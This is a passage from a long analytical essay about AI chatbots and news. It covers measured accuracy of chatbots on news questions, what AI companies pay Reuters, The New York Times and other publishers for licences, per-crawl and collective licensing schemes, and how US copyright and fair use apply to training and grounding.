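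The 45 percent figure describes products from mid-2025, and tests of newer models show better results on simple facts. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, questioned six chatbots every day for two weeks in February 2026 about stories the BBC had published that day. They asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 percent right, followed by Grok 4 (95.0), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4) and GPT-5 (85.0). GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0 percent right.

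Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok doesn't mean much. The multiple-choice format is a bigger problem, because real users don't give a chatbot five answers to choose from. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the options, and accuracy fell from 87 percent with them to about 71 percent without. Guessing explains only a little of this drop. If a chatbot can answer a share k of the questions without the options and guesses the rest from five choices, it scores k + 0.2(1 − k), so a score of 87 percent implies that it can answer about 84 percent without guessing. The chatbots must also have used the options to work out what kind of detail to look for.

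Switching off web search lowered the models' scores on questions about the United States and Canada by 31 to 46 percentage points. That is better evidence for Galloni's claim that AI companies need journalism than anything she cited in the lecture.

More than 70 percent of the mistakes came from the search, which found nothing useful or found a different source with different details. When a chatbot found the right article, it nearly always drew the right answer from it. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other five languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but when they answered Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Some of the gap may exist because the test sent every question from servers in the United States and because the BBC's Hindi service covers more local news.

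Chatbots did far worse when a question contained a mistake. One question correctly stated that nine people missing after an avalanche near Lake Tahoe had died, then asked who the six survivors were. One of the answer options repeated the BBC's description of the nine victims. On questions like this, Grok 4 scored 70 percent and GPT-5 only 19 percent, close to the 17 percent expected from guessing randomly among six options. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64 percent of the time. The researchers used only 100 such questions per model, all in English, and wrote them to mislead, so the scores probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary use, although people do often misremember the news.

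A test in August gave a more reassuring result. The American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv. Russia had in fact shelled it in June, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked false stories from Russia, China and Iran and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

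In Galloni's figures, 32 percent of people trust news from search and 20 percent trust news from AI, but the chatbots were safer than search on these questions. A search engine can show a propaganda site and leave the reader to judge it, while a chatbot can compare several pages and label one as false.

The two tests can be reconciled. Journalists and fact-checkers quickly rebut a famous lie about a monastery, and a chatbot can find the rebuttal, but nobody publishes a rebuttal of a small error about an avalanche. A chatbot that catches a lie may still cite the outlets that spread it. In September, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) found that chatbots were still passing on material from sanctioned Russian state media (Euronews, *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds*, 2026). Suzgun and colleagues had also found GPT-4o mini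 often citing the Arabic site of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, in February.

Longer answers give a chatbot more chances to be wrong. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put 3,135 political prompts to four models in May, with web search available. They split each answer into factual claims and had an AI judge check each one.

| Model, May 2026 | Answers with at least one false claim | Claims per answer | Share of claims that are false |
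|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

A small error rate per claim becomes a large one per answer. If Claude's mistakes were distributed at random, about 53 percent of its answers (1 − 0.957¹⁷) would contain at least one. The actual figure is 41 percent, which suggests that the mistakes cluster in some answers. Grok was right slightly more often than Claude per claim, but it made more claims, so slightly more of its answers contained an error. The last column is more relevant to a reader who wants one fact, and the first to someone relying on the whole answer.

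GPT-5.5's lead is very large, but the judge that decided which claims were false was built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. A model may miss errors that it would make itself, so the design could favour OpenAI. The judge was also sometimes too strict. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the human experts had called true, and found the judge's verdict correct, or at least defensible, in 60 percent of them. The experts often disagreed among themselves too, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, they were divided over the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, which depends largely on what counts as "most".

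OpenAI's GPT-5 came fifth of six in February, and its successor came first of four in May on a different task. A single error rate for "AI", or even for "ChatGPT", therefore leaves out most of what matters. The companies have released newer models since May, which probably do better again. On this evidence, a chatbot with web search is now fairly reliable for a plainly worded question about a well-covered event, but much less reliable for a local story, a muddled question or a long political explanation.

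### Which mistakes a contract can fix

Galloni's conditions for selling news include proper representation and proper attribution. Whether they would help depends on what has gone wrong.

Some answers contain the wrong fact. The BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors. When Suzgun and colleagues asked chatbots about the story, the chatbots found English-language pages instead and answered 10 to 12 percent. They copied those pages accurately, and the higher figure may be right under another definition, but it isn't what the BBC reported. Neither of Galloni's conditions covers this case, because a publisher can't demand that a company represent its article properly if the company's software never opened it.

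Licensing could still improve accuracy, a benefit she didn't mention. If most mistakes happen because the search misses the right article, a paid feed that delivers the article directly should prevent some of them. This may be the best commercial argument for licensing, because it offers the AI company a better product rather than appealing to its conscience. But a feed helps only with events the licensed publisher has covered, and many of the Hindi failures concerned incidents in villages, where a news agency may have no reporters either.

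Other answers name the wrong source. In June 2025 Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini credited Radio France for its answer but linked to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper, and nothing in the answer came from that video. In a legal dispute over false claims in AI Overviews, Google has argued that people can check the sources for themselves, according to The Decoder, but Gemini's link would have taken them to the wrong publisher.

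The attribution condition is meant to address such cases. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC produced to accompany their study lists wrong credit for syndicated material, the main risk for an agency, as a separate error. A contract can require a chatbot to credit Reuters for Reuters text, but it is less useful when the chatbot attributes to Reuters something it never wrote.

AI news answers probably leave out a credit more often than they give a false one. All the questions in the February test came from BBC stories, yet Claude and GPT-4o mini never cited the BBC. GPT-5 cited it in 0.2 percent of its answers and Grok 4 in 28.5 percent. The BBC tries to keep AI crawlers out, so the companies that cite it least may be the ones that respect that. Their models still got most answers right by using other outlets that had the same facts. Those outlets may have got the facts from the BBC or found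 them independently, and a list of links can't show which.

The third kind of mistake changes a report's meaning. The Radio France segment that Gemini used in its answer about Musk was satire, and Gemini presented its jokes as evidence. Gemini also altered a quotation by adding words that weren't in the broadcaster's transcript. Galloni was referring to this kind of change when she said clients may not alter the editorial meaning of a report, and a customer that made such a change would be in breach.

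Galloni's condition would be hard to enforce, because a chatbot writes a new answer for each person and the publisher usually never sees it. Radio France found Gemini's mistake because it was running a test. To enforce the condition, Reuters would need the right to test its customers' chatbots regularly or to see samples of their answers. Galloni didn't say whether Reuters's contracts include either right.

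### Half of everything online

In the same passage Galloni said that AI-generated content "by some measures accounts for more than 50 percent of overall online content". She didn't name the measure. The search marketing firm Graphite published the best-known estimate of this size in October 2025, in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*.

Graphite ran 65,000 English-language articles from the Common Crawl archive, published from 2020 to 2025, through Surfer's commercial AI detector. It counted an article as AI-generated if the detector classified most of the text as machine-written. By late 2024 about half of new articles met that test, and the share then levelled off.

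Detectors would have to be very inaccurate to overturn this result. If a detector caught every AI article and wrongly flagged 5 percent of human ones, a measured AI share of 50 percent would mean a true share of about 47 percent. The sample is a more serious weakness. Many news publishers block Common Crawl's crawler, so its archive has too few articles by professional reporters. Articles are also only one part of "overall online content", which includes videos, photographs, forum posts and social media.

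Article counts also don't measure readership. A machine-written marketing page that nobody opens counts as much as a Reuters investigation. Graphite found that people wrote 86 percent of the articles in Google's search results. The share of AI text is also much lower than half in newspapers. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American papers in which about 9 percent of new articles were partly or wholly AI-generated, mostly in smaller local papers and rarely with any notice to readers.

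Machine-written pages could still make chatbots less accurate if chatbots used them as sources. The four models in *NewsBench* don't seem to rely mainly on such pages. Wilde and colleagues scored the models' cited sources from 0 to 100, and the averages ranged from 74 for Grok to 82 for Claude. Claude had the highest-scoring sources but gave answers containing a false claim more than four times as often as GPT-5.5, whose sources scored about the same as Grok's. An AI company that buys better reporting will still have to make sure its model uses that reporting correctly.

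## What AI companies pay for news, and whether it is enough

Galloni gave no prices for Reuters' AI deals, and few publishers disclose theirs. But Reuters belongs to a listed company that must report its results quarterly, so outsiders can learn more about Reuters' AI income than about most publishers'.

### What the contract covers

A licensing deal has to specify whether the AI company may train a model on the publisher's articles, fetch them to ground answers, show extracts to users, or do some combination of these. Nine's July agreement with Microsoft, for example, is for grounding.

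AI companies mainly need a news archive to train a model, and they may pay for it only once. Grounding, in which a model looks up current news to answer a question, requires a live feed that publishers can charge for every month. Because newsrooms have to pay their staff every month, a smaller recurring fee for a feed may be more useful to them than a larger fee for an archive.

When a grounding deal expires, the publisher switches off the feed, but when a training deal expires, the model has already learned from the archive. A contract can forbid the buyer to train new models on the archive, but the seller should probably treat a training licence as close to a permanent sale. To a company that expects a 10 percent annual return, a one-off payment of $10 million is worth only as much as $1 million a year forever.

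Galloni's three conditions fit into such a contract fairly easily. To ensure proper representation, the contract can ban the buyer from altering a report's editorial meaning and require it to fix any breach. A live feed helps because Reuters can send a correction and require the buyer to stop using the old version. The clause still depends on the buyer accepting responsibility for what its chatbot does with the news. Australian editors who spoke to researchers at the University of Technology Sydney were sceptical that AI companies would do so (UTS, 2025).

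Proper attribution means a credit, usually with a link. The link is worth more to a newspaper, which earns money from visits to its website, than to Reuters, which earns most of its money from contracts.

Proper payment can be a fixed fee, a fee for each use, or a guaranteed minimum plus a usage fee. Suppose an AI company owes 2 cents for every answer that draws on a publisher's reports, with a minimum of $1 million a year. It pays more than the minimum only if it produces over 50 million such answers in a year. The publisher therefore has a guaranteed income if the chatbot fails and shares in the gains if it succeeds. But only the AI company can count the answers, so the publisher needs the right to audit the count.

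Galloni's conditions don't cover how long the buyer may keep the material or which products may include it. A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of The New York Times, covers more of this when he advises publishers to ask whether they keep "any meaningful say over how your work is used".

### What Reuters has earned

Meta is Reuters' best-known AI customer. In October 2024 the two companies confirmed a multi-year deal that lets Meta's chatbot use Reuters reports to answer questions about the news. That month Microsoft also named Reuters as one of the sources for Copilot Daily, a spoken summary of the news. The companies did not disclose the price of either deal.

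Thomson Reuters reports the agency's revenue separately from that of its much larger legal and tax businesses. It describes most of the agency's AI licensing as "transactional", meaning the money comes from individual sales and may not recur. It also gives "organic" growth rates, which exclude the effects of currency movements and of buying or selling businesses.

Reuters made significant AI licensing sales as early as the last quarter of 2023. Thomson Reuters, its parent company, said these sales were part of the reason growth looked weak in the same quarter of 2024. They were large enough that executives cited their absence as one reason the whole company's profit margin had fallen by 1.3 percentage points, on quarterly revenue of about $1.9 billion.

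Reuters had another large AI sale in the first quarter of 2024. It had no comparable sale in the first quarter of 2025, and its organic revenue fell 7 percent, Thomson Reuters told investors. If the agency's revenue in the earlier quarter was about $200 million, close to what it took in during later quarters, the drop was about $14 million. The 2024 sale was probably larger than that, since the agency's other revenue presumably grew.

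Both sales came before the Meta and Microsoft deals were public. Reuters either had already sold something to one of those companies or had a large AI customer that it hasn't named.

More AI money arrived in the third quarter of 2024 and helped raise the agency's organic revenue by 8 percent, according to Thomson Reuters' *TRI Q3 2024 Earnings Call* (2024). Executives said on the call that these contracts had "a growing recurring revenue component" (Thomson Reuters (2024)). That would be good news for the newsroom, but they didn't say how large the recurring part was.

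Thomson Reuters reported $5 million of transactional AI licensing for the last quarter of 2025, out of agency revenue of $232 million. Finviz, a financial website, listed this as the first reason for the agency's 6 percent growth that quarter, ahead of a price rise in its contract with the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG). But the growth was about $13 million, so AI licensing can't account for half of it.

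The agency grew 4 percent in the second quarter of 2026, which Thomson Reuters attributed to its agency business and the LSEG contract. In the third quarter, revenue rose 12 percent, from $207 million to $232 million, according to Thomson Reuters (2026). The Austrian news agency APA attributed this rise to higher licence income from the use of news in AI training (*Thomson Reuters steigert Umsatz und hebt Jahresziele an*, trend, 2026).

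The size of that AI income can only be guessed. If the rest of Reuters' income had kept growing at 4 percent, it would have added about $8 million, and AI licensing would account for the remaining increase of roughly $17 million. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the growth in the spring may already have included some AI money.

Reuters is therefore earning real money from AI companies, and Galloni was right to describe them as paying clients. But the income is irregular. If Reuters hired 100 reporters after a good quarter, at the $100,000 each assumed earlier, it would owe them $10 million every year, whether or not anyone bought another archive.

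Reuters gets steadier income from its LSEG contract, which dates from 2018 and runs for 30 years. Financial firms get Reuters news only through LSEG's products. Thomson Reuters describes the news agreement as its largest customer relationship, at about 5 percent of the company's total revenue. That works out at roughly $370 million a year, or around two-fifths of Reuters' revenue. In an average quarter, the agreement brings in about 18 times as much as AI licensing did at the end of 2025.

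An AI deal on similar terms would transform the agency's finances. But an AI company seems to have little reason to sign one, because chatbots and their makers change so quickly that nobody can predict who will need a news feed in 2056.

### What other sellers have got

Most known prices for other publishers' deals come from press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2024 that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI, partly as credits for using OpenAI's technology. The deal includes Australian papers that Michael Miller runs, so his complaint about "theft" can't be aimed at every AI company.

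The New York Times made its first generative AI licensing deal in May 2025, with Amazon. The deal lets Amazon train its models on the paper's journalism and show summaries and short extracts in products such as its voice assistant, Alexa. The Wall Street Journal put the price at $20 million to $25 million a year.

The Associated Press, one of Reuters' closest rivals, licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI in July 2023 and agreed in January 2025 to supply current news to Google's Gemini chatbot. Google also has an agreement to use AAP's news in Gemini. None of these agreements has a published price. AAP became a not-for-profit agency six years ago and serves hundreds of outlets, many of them in regional areas, as Farid noted. A fee too small to matter much to News Corp could therefore keep several AAP reporters employed.

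The prices are hard to compare with each other because they cover different rights and different amounts of text, but Amazon's payment can be compared with what the Times spends. By Sulzberger's count, the Times spent more than $2 billion in 2025 to publish nearly half a million articles, photographs, videos and podcasts, or over $4,000 per item. Amazon's payment comes to about $40 to $50 per item, even if all of it is counted toward these new items and none toward the right to use older articles.

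A newspaper can sell the same article to many buyers, but the Times would need at least 80 customers paying as much as Amazon to cover its costs from AI licensing alone. Sulzberger counts six leading AI companies. If each paid $25 million a year, the Times would receive $150 million, or no more than 7.5 percent of its costs.

His $2 billion almost certainly covers more than reporting. The whole company had revenue of about $2.6 billion in 2024, so a cost of more than $2 billion must include most of what it spends, such as printing, software and marketing. The Amazon money would cover a larger share of the newsroom's costs alone, but still nowhere near all of them.

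### Charging by the page

Large publishers can afford to negotiate a contract. A local paper whose articles are worth $5,000 a year to an AI company can't sensibly spend $20,000 on lawyers to agree a price, and the AI company doesn't want to negotiate separately with 50,000 websites. Several newer systems try to remove the cost of negotiating.

Cloudflare introduced one of them, called pay per crawl, in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's server can respond with code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The crawler's owner can pay for the page or go without it. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site. TollBit runs a similar system for publishers.

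A publisher's income from AI crawlers depends on how many pages they request and how much AI companies will pay for each. The invented newspaper from earlier loses $26,000 a month when a third of its search visits disappear. If AI crawlers request a million of its pages a month at a tenth of a cent each, it earns $1,000. To recover the full loss, it would have to charge 2.6 cents a page, slightly more than it earns in advertising from a human visit. AI companies would probably request far fewer pages at that price.

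A toll also works only if no other site gives the same dispatch away. Even if every site charges, each has a reason to undercut the others, so the price falls towards the cost of serving the page, which is almost nothing.

A Reuters client that charges crawlers for access to its pages may be selling Reuters' text to an AI company for a fraction of a cent, although its contract with Reuters may only allow it to publish the text. Reuters could forbid such sales or demand a share of the proceeds, but it would first have to know about them.

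Machine-readable licences state such terms on the site itself. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard launched in September 2025 with the support of Reddit, Yahoo and other companies, lets a site add licensing terms to its robots.txt file. The site can ask for a credit, a subscription, a payment for each crawl or a payment each time a model uses the page in an answer. A payment per answer is closer to what the news is worth than a payment per crawl, because a company can fetch a page once and use it in many answers. But the publisher can't see those answers, and crawlers can ignore an RSL licence, as they can any other request in robots.txt.

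In February 2026, Microsoft announced a marketplace where AI products can license articles from many publishers, who are paid according to use. Perplexity, an AI search company, set aside $42.5 million for publishers in August 2025 and promised them 80 percent of the revenue from a $5 monthly subscription. That gives publishers $48 a year from each subscriber. Even if Reuters received all of that money, the plan would need about 5.4 million subscribers to pay for its 2,600 journalists at the assumed $100,000 each.

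There is little public evidence of what these systems have paid. Promised funds and lists of participants are little guide to what a typical newspaper receives. Sulzberger doubts that either licensing deals or payments for individual crawls will replace what publishers lose, and says the vast majority of news publishers expect no significant income from AI platforms.

### Selling together

Collective licensing might do more than any of these to raise the price. A single organisation sells a licence on behalf of many publishers and divides the income among them, as music collecting societies do for bars that play recorded songs. The group behind RSL wants to work this way, and Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency has been developing a collective licence for AI training.

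The economic argument for collective licensing is strong. Suppose a chatbot company would pay $1 million a year for reliable coverage of one city, and ten newspapers could each supply it. If they negotiate separately, the company can replace any of them with one of the other nine, so the price falls towards zero. If they sell one licence together, the company has to deal with the group, which can ask for most of the $1 million and share it among the newspapers.

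Bargaining collectively works only if nearly all newspapers join. An eleventh newspaper that stays outside can offer the same coverage for $50,000 and drive down the price for everyone, and it has a strong incentive to do so. Competition law may also prevent rivals from agreeing on a price without a regulator's permission.

Australian publishers don't sound confident that they could bargain together. Craig McCosker, a product manager at the ABC, told the researchers that publishers needed to bargain as a block, but "the industry is diverse, with lots of different interests" (UTS). The ABC relies mainly on public money, while Nine relies on advertising and subscriptions. A news agency wants a high price for text that a newspaper might give away in return for links.

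Sulzberger tells publishers to study how musicians got through their fight with Napster, the file-sharing service that let people copy songs for free. Spotify now pays for the music it streams, though he acknowledges that it has critics. News is harder to protect this way because readers who want to know who won an election will accept one sentence in a chatbot's own words, whereas listeners who want a particular song won't accept a description of it.

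### How far the money goes

The table compares AI income with what it would have to support. The second Reuters figure is the rough estimate above, and the News Corp figure assumes OpenAI pays the reported total in five equal parts.

| Seller | AI income | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, last quarter of 2025 | $5 million | Agency revenue of $232 million | 2% |
| Reuters, third quarter of 2026 | About $17 million more than a year before | Agency revenue of $232 million | 7% |
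| The New York Times, from Amazon | $20–25 million a year | Costs of more than $2 billion | About 1% |
| News Corp, from OpenAI | About $50 million a year | Annual revenue of about $8.5 billion | 0.6% |

OpenAI's payments are a small share of News Corp's revenue partly because the company also sells books and runs property websites. They equal a little over 1 percent of the combined revenue of its newspapers and Dow Jones business. Amazon's payments would cover about four days of The New York Times's costs each year.

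Profit may be a better measure than revenue of what AI licensing is worth to Reuters. The agency has already paid for the reporting, so nearly all the money from an extra sale is profit. In the last quarter of 2025, its adjusted profit before interest, tax and depreciation was $48 million. The $5 million from AI licensing was only 2 percent of revenue, but it could account for about a tenth of that profit, which is enough to make a manager reconsider closing a bureau.

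AI companies' payments can't fund a whole newsroom at present prices, but they could replace the revenue an agency loses when some clients leave. In the earlier example of a $500,000 investigation with 2,000 clients, losing a tenth of the clients raised the price for the rest from $250 to about $278. If AI companies together paid $50,000 of the cost, the remaining 1,800 clients would again pay $250 each. Replacing lost revenue this way is a realistic aim for an agency that loses customers slowly, and Reuters may have come fairly close to it in the third quarter of 2026.

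A newspaper that depends on search has more lost revenue to replace. This year it may lose readers to AI answers and also lose advertising, while payments from a contract worth 1 percent of its revenue stay fixed for five years.

Sulzberger argues that AI companies could pay far more. He says they need talent, computing power, energy and data to build their products, and that they pay for the first three, often extravagantly, but try to take the data for free. Private investment in AI in the United States was nearly $350 billion in 2025. He estimates from the few reported deals that less than half of 1 percent of that goes to the people and companies whose work supplies the data.

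Half of 1 percent of $350 billion is $1.75 billion. That money would have to cover journalists, novelists, musicians, film studios and everyone else. Even if news publishers got all of it, they would receive less than Sulzberger says one newspaper spent on its journalism in a year.

The comparison shows that AI companies have the money, but it is a poor guide to how much they should pay. Most of the $350 billion is going into chips and buildings that investors hope will earn money later, and that spending doesn't measure how much news is worth to a chatbot. A better measure would be how much more people will pay for a chatbot with good reporting than for one without it, which the companies know and publishers mostly don't.

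### Would the money produce more reporting?

The simplest argument for AI companies paying for original reporting is that it gives publishers more reason to do it, and this is basically right. An investigation that might not be worth $500,000 to a newspaper's own readers could be worth it if chatbot users helped pay.

But the form of payment matters. A fixed annual fee is the same whether the newsroom finds a mass grave in Syria or rewrites press releases. A usage fee rewards whatever people ask chatbots about, and people ask about football scores more than war crimes. Neither pays directly for an expensive story that few people look up. A contract could do so by tying part of the fee to the number of reporters or foreign bureaus the publisher keeps, though a publisher might not want an AI company involved in those decisions.

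Owners can also spend the money on something other than journalism. Thomson Reuters told investors that it spent $1 billion buying back its own shares in 2025, which is more than the Reuters news agency takes in during a year. It completed another $600 million of buybacks in 2026. The company could evidently afford more reporters without any AI licensing income, so that income matters to Reuters mainly because it strengthens the case for investing in news.

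Small publishers get much less out of the present system. Sulzberger acknowledges that many of them have had their work used without any offer of payment. If only large publishers sign deals, the money may widen the gap between them and small ones. A national newspaper could use its fees to hire the best reporter from a local one. Marketplaces and collective licences could help small publishers get paid, but a share based on use would still be small for a paper that covers a town of 20,000 people.

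Newspapers were also declining long before chatbots. Sulzberger cites estimates that, over two decades, the United States has lost 75 percent of its journalists and more than 3,000 newspapers, while newspapers' combined advertising income has fallen 80 percent. Suppose a newspaper's annual advertising income fell from $10 million to $2 million over that time. An AI deal worth 1 percent of its current advertising income would bring in $20,000 a year, so it would need 400 such deals to replace the lost $8 million.

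This is a good reply to the claim that licensing will save journalism, but a weaker one to the demand for payment. A newspaper that has lost most of its advertising to Google and Meta has fewer reserves, so a further loss to AI answers can do it more harm. Its earlier losses also don't reduce what an AI company owes it for using its work.

Reuters also investigates the companies that buy its news, so depending on their money is a more serious worry. In 2025 it reported that Meta had knowingly exposed users to harmful chatbots and profited from large numbers of fraudulent advertisements. Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children, and the company changed the guidelines after the story appeared. The series won a Pulitzer Prize. Meta's licensing deal with Reuters was already public while the reporters were working on the series.

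Galloni told this story in Sydney without mentioning the contract. The story is probably the best evidence that the Trust Principles work. She also said that Steve Hasker, the chief executive of Thomson Reuters, had never tried to steer her away from a subject, even when the agency's reporting had hurt the company's other business (radioinfo). But AI licensing was still a small part of Reuters' income in 2025. A newsroom that got a third of its money from Meta would find it much harder to stay independent, and a local paper has no Founders Share to protect it.

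### To sell or to fight

Sulzberger gave his speech at the World News Media Congress in Marseille in June, less than two months before Galloni's lecture. He called the AI companies' use of journalism a "brazen theft of intellectual property" and told the publishers there that they had been too quiet and too divided. He wanted them to defend their rights, lobby for laws to protect them, and join forces with other creative industries.

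He considers licensing "reasonable" but says they should "deal carefully" and ask whether the price is anywhere near fair. Galloni also wants fair payment. The two differ mainly in emphasis, because they sell different things to different customers.

The Times depends on readers who come to it directly. Another piece of Sulzberger's advice is to "be a destination first", so that readers learn to go to the newspaper instead of finding its work on someone else's platform. A chatbot that uses Times articles to answer questions competes with the Times for those readers. The advice would make little sense for most of Reuters' business, because the agency has always reached people through others.

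The Times should therefore demand a higher price than Reuters for the same amount of text. Whether it can get that price depends on what happens if it refuses a lower offer. Suppose AI answers cost a newspaper $312,000 a year, as in the earlier example, and the AI company will use the newspaper's articles with or without a contract. The newspaper may well accept $20,000, because refusing would leave it with nothing, although the fee covers only about 6 percent of its loss. If it could stop the company from using its work, and so avoid the loss, it would have no reason to accept less than $312,000.

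Sulzberger describes the same weakness when he says that the companies "have already taken your content and intend to use it regardless". Today's prices are a bad measure of what news is worth because they reflect what publishers will accept when they can't easily say no. A successful lawsuit would change that, but few other newspapers could afford one like the Times' case against OpenAI and Microsoft, which had already lasted two and a half years and cost more than $20 million, about what Amazon pays the Times in a year.

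Sulzberger lists and rejects several of the AI companies' answers to this, including that nobody owns facts and that deals take too long and cost too much. He replies that hiring lawyers is far cheaper than building data centres. That is obviously true for a contract with The New York Times, but less convincing for the millions of small sites whose pages also end up in training data. The companies have a point about those sites unless publishers can offer one licence that covers a great many of them.

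He also objects that the companies advertise their deals with publishers while telling courts and legislators that they owe publishers nothing. This does look cynical, but the two positions can be consistent, because a company may pay for a clean, fast feed while denying that it has to pay for text on the open web. This should worry publishers, because if a company pays only for convenience, it can stop whenever copying becomes more convenient.

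Several publishers license their work to some AI companies while suing others. The New York Times licenses its work to Amazon and is suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. News Corp sells to OpenAI, and two of its subsidiaries, Dow Jones and the New York Post, sued Perplexity in October 2024. These positions are consistent, because the publishers license to companies that pay and sue those they accuse of using their work without paying. The lawsuits also give other AI companies more reason to sign a contract, which brings better access and removes the risk of being sued.

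Galloni told her Sydney audience that the newspapers' lawsuits were important "for all of us", but she spent most of her time on selling news to AI companies. If the Times wins, Reuters can ask its AI customers for more when their contracts come up for renewal, without having paid any of the $20 million the Times has spent on its lawsuit. If the Times loses, those customers may question whether they need to pay Reuters at all.

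## Whether copyright law requires AI companies to pay

American judges have ruled on AI systems trained on legal summaries and on books, but none has yet decided whether a company may train a chatbot on newspaper articles without a licence. Publishers and AI companies are therefore negotiating prices without knowing whether the law requires any payment. By the end of August, copyright owners had brought 139 suits against AI companies in the United States, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026).

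### What copyright covers in a news report

Copyright protects a journalist's wording, but not the facts in the story. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that anyone may use facts, however much work it took to collect them. If Reuters alone discovers that a minister has resigned, it can stop a website from reprinting its story, but not from reporting the resignation in different words.

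Copyright protects the wording of a news report but not the facts in it, which is awkward for a news agency. A team working in five cities found the mass grave in Syria, and the most valuable part of their work was that fact, which copyright doesn't cover. Factgenie can now draft the wording in seconds. A federal appeals court also held in 2025 that a work must have a human author to get copyright, so an alert written entirely by software may have none.

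News agency style makes the protection even weaker. There are only a few clear ways to write that the Bank of England has raised interest rates by a quarter of a point. Under the merger doctrine, nobody can own a sentence if owning it would mean owning the idea. A long investigation or a photograph has much stronger protection, because its maker chose among many ways to tell the story or frame the picture.

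An article's wording still matters in AI cases because the software usually copies the whole article before doing anything else with it. A publisher can sue over that copy, whether it was made for training or grounding, even if no reader ever sees it.

### What remains of the hot news rule

The Associated Press once won protection for the news itself. During the First World War, Britain and France barred William Randolph Hearst's International News Service (INS) from using their cables because they objected to its war coverage. INS staff took AP's news from bulletin boards and early newspaper editions in New York and telegraphed it across the country. Because of the time difference, Hearst's papers in the West could print it as early as AP's members there.

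In International News Service v. Associated Press (1918), the Supreme Court accepted that nobody owns facts, but ruled that INS couldn't take a competitor's news while it was still fresh enough to sell. Justice Mahlon Pitney wrote that INS was trying to "reap where it has not sown". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes would have required only that INS credit AP. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented because he thought published knowledge is free for everyone to use and that only legislators should create a new property right in news.

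Galloni's argument is much like Pitney's, but little of Pitney's rule survives. In 1938 the Supreme Court abolished the kind of federal judge-made law he had relied on and left such questions to the states. The Copyright Act of 1976 then overrode most state claims equivalent to copyright.

The federal appeals court in New York kept a narrow version of this claim in 1997, in a case about basketball scores sent to pagers. An agency must show that gathering the information costs money, that the information is time-sensitive, and that a direct competitor is free-riding on its work in a way that would seriously threaten the existence or quality of its service. In 2011 the same court rejected a claim by banks against a website that had reported their stock recommendations.

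AP came closest to reviving the hot news rule in 2009, when a New York judge let it pursue a claim against All Headline News, a company that paid people to rewrite AP stories. The two sides settled. The case would closely resemble current AI disputes if a language model had done the rewriting. But in April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed The New York Times's misappropriation claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, ruling that copyright law overrides them. Reuters would also find it hard to prove that AI threatens its existence, because it has just had a quarter of strong growth.

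### The four factors

Because the hot news doctrine is so weak, American publishers have to rely mainly on copyright, and the AI companies' main defence is fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the work's market or value. Purpose and market effect usually decide the case.

A use is "transformative" if it has a different purpose from the original or adds something new. Google scanned more than 20 million books so that people could search inside them, and the New York appeals court ruled in 2015 that this was fair use. AI companies say training is similar because the software copies articles to learn how language works, and readers never see the copies. In the appeal of Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, Tushnet and four other law professors argued that training is fair use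 (Tushnet, 2025, *A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs*).

Publishers reply that companies train models to make products that earn money by answering questions, including questions about the news, and not just to study language. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation over Warhol's portrait of the singer Prince, because a magazine had used it for much the same purpose as the photograph it was based on. After that ruling, a new form isn't enough to justify a copy that serves the same purpose as the original.

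The other two factors matter less for training. News is published and factual, which favors the AI company. Copying whole articles weakens the company's fair use defense, though courts accept complete copies when a transformative purpose requires them.

Grounded answers are harder to defend as fair use. A newspaper publishes an article to tell people what happened, and a chatbot that retrieves the article uses it for the same purpose. The US Copyright Office concluded in a 2025 report that grounding is less likely to be transformative when the system summarizes retrieved works, such as news articles.

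AP has already won a similar case. Meltwater, a monitoring service, copied AP stories from the open web and sent its clients excerpts with links. In 2013 a New York judge rejected Meltwater's fair use defence, partly because its service was a substitute for others that paid AP for a licence. Meltwater's customers clicked through to the stories only 0.08 percent of the time. In 2018 the New York appeals court ruled for Fox News against TVEyes, which let subscribers search and watch recorded news broadcasts without paying the broadcaster.

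But Meltwater sent out AP's own sentences, while a chatbot mostly writes new ones. This makes the evidence on lost readers less useful in court than publishers might hope. If people don't click through to a newspaper because an AI summary tells them the date of a hospital's closure, the newspaper has lost visits because the summary gave them a fact it doesn't own. A judge should count only the harm from copying protected wording, which nobody has measured.

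### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

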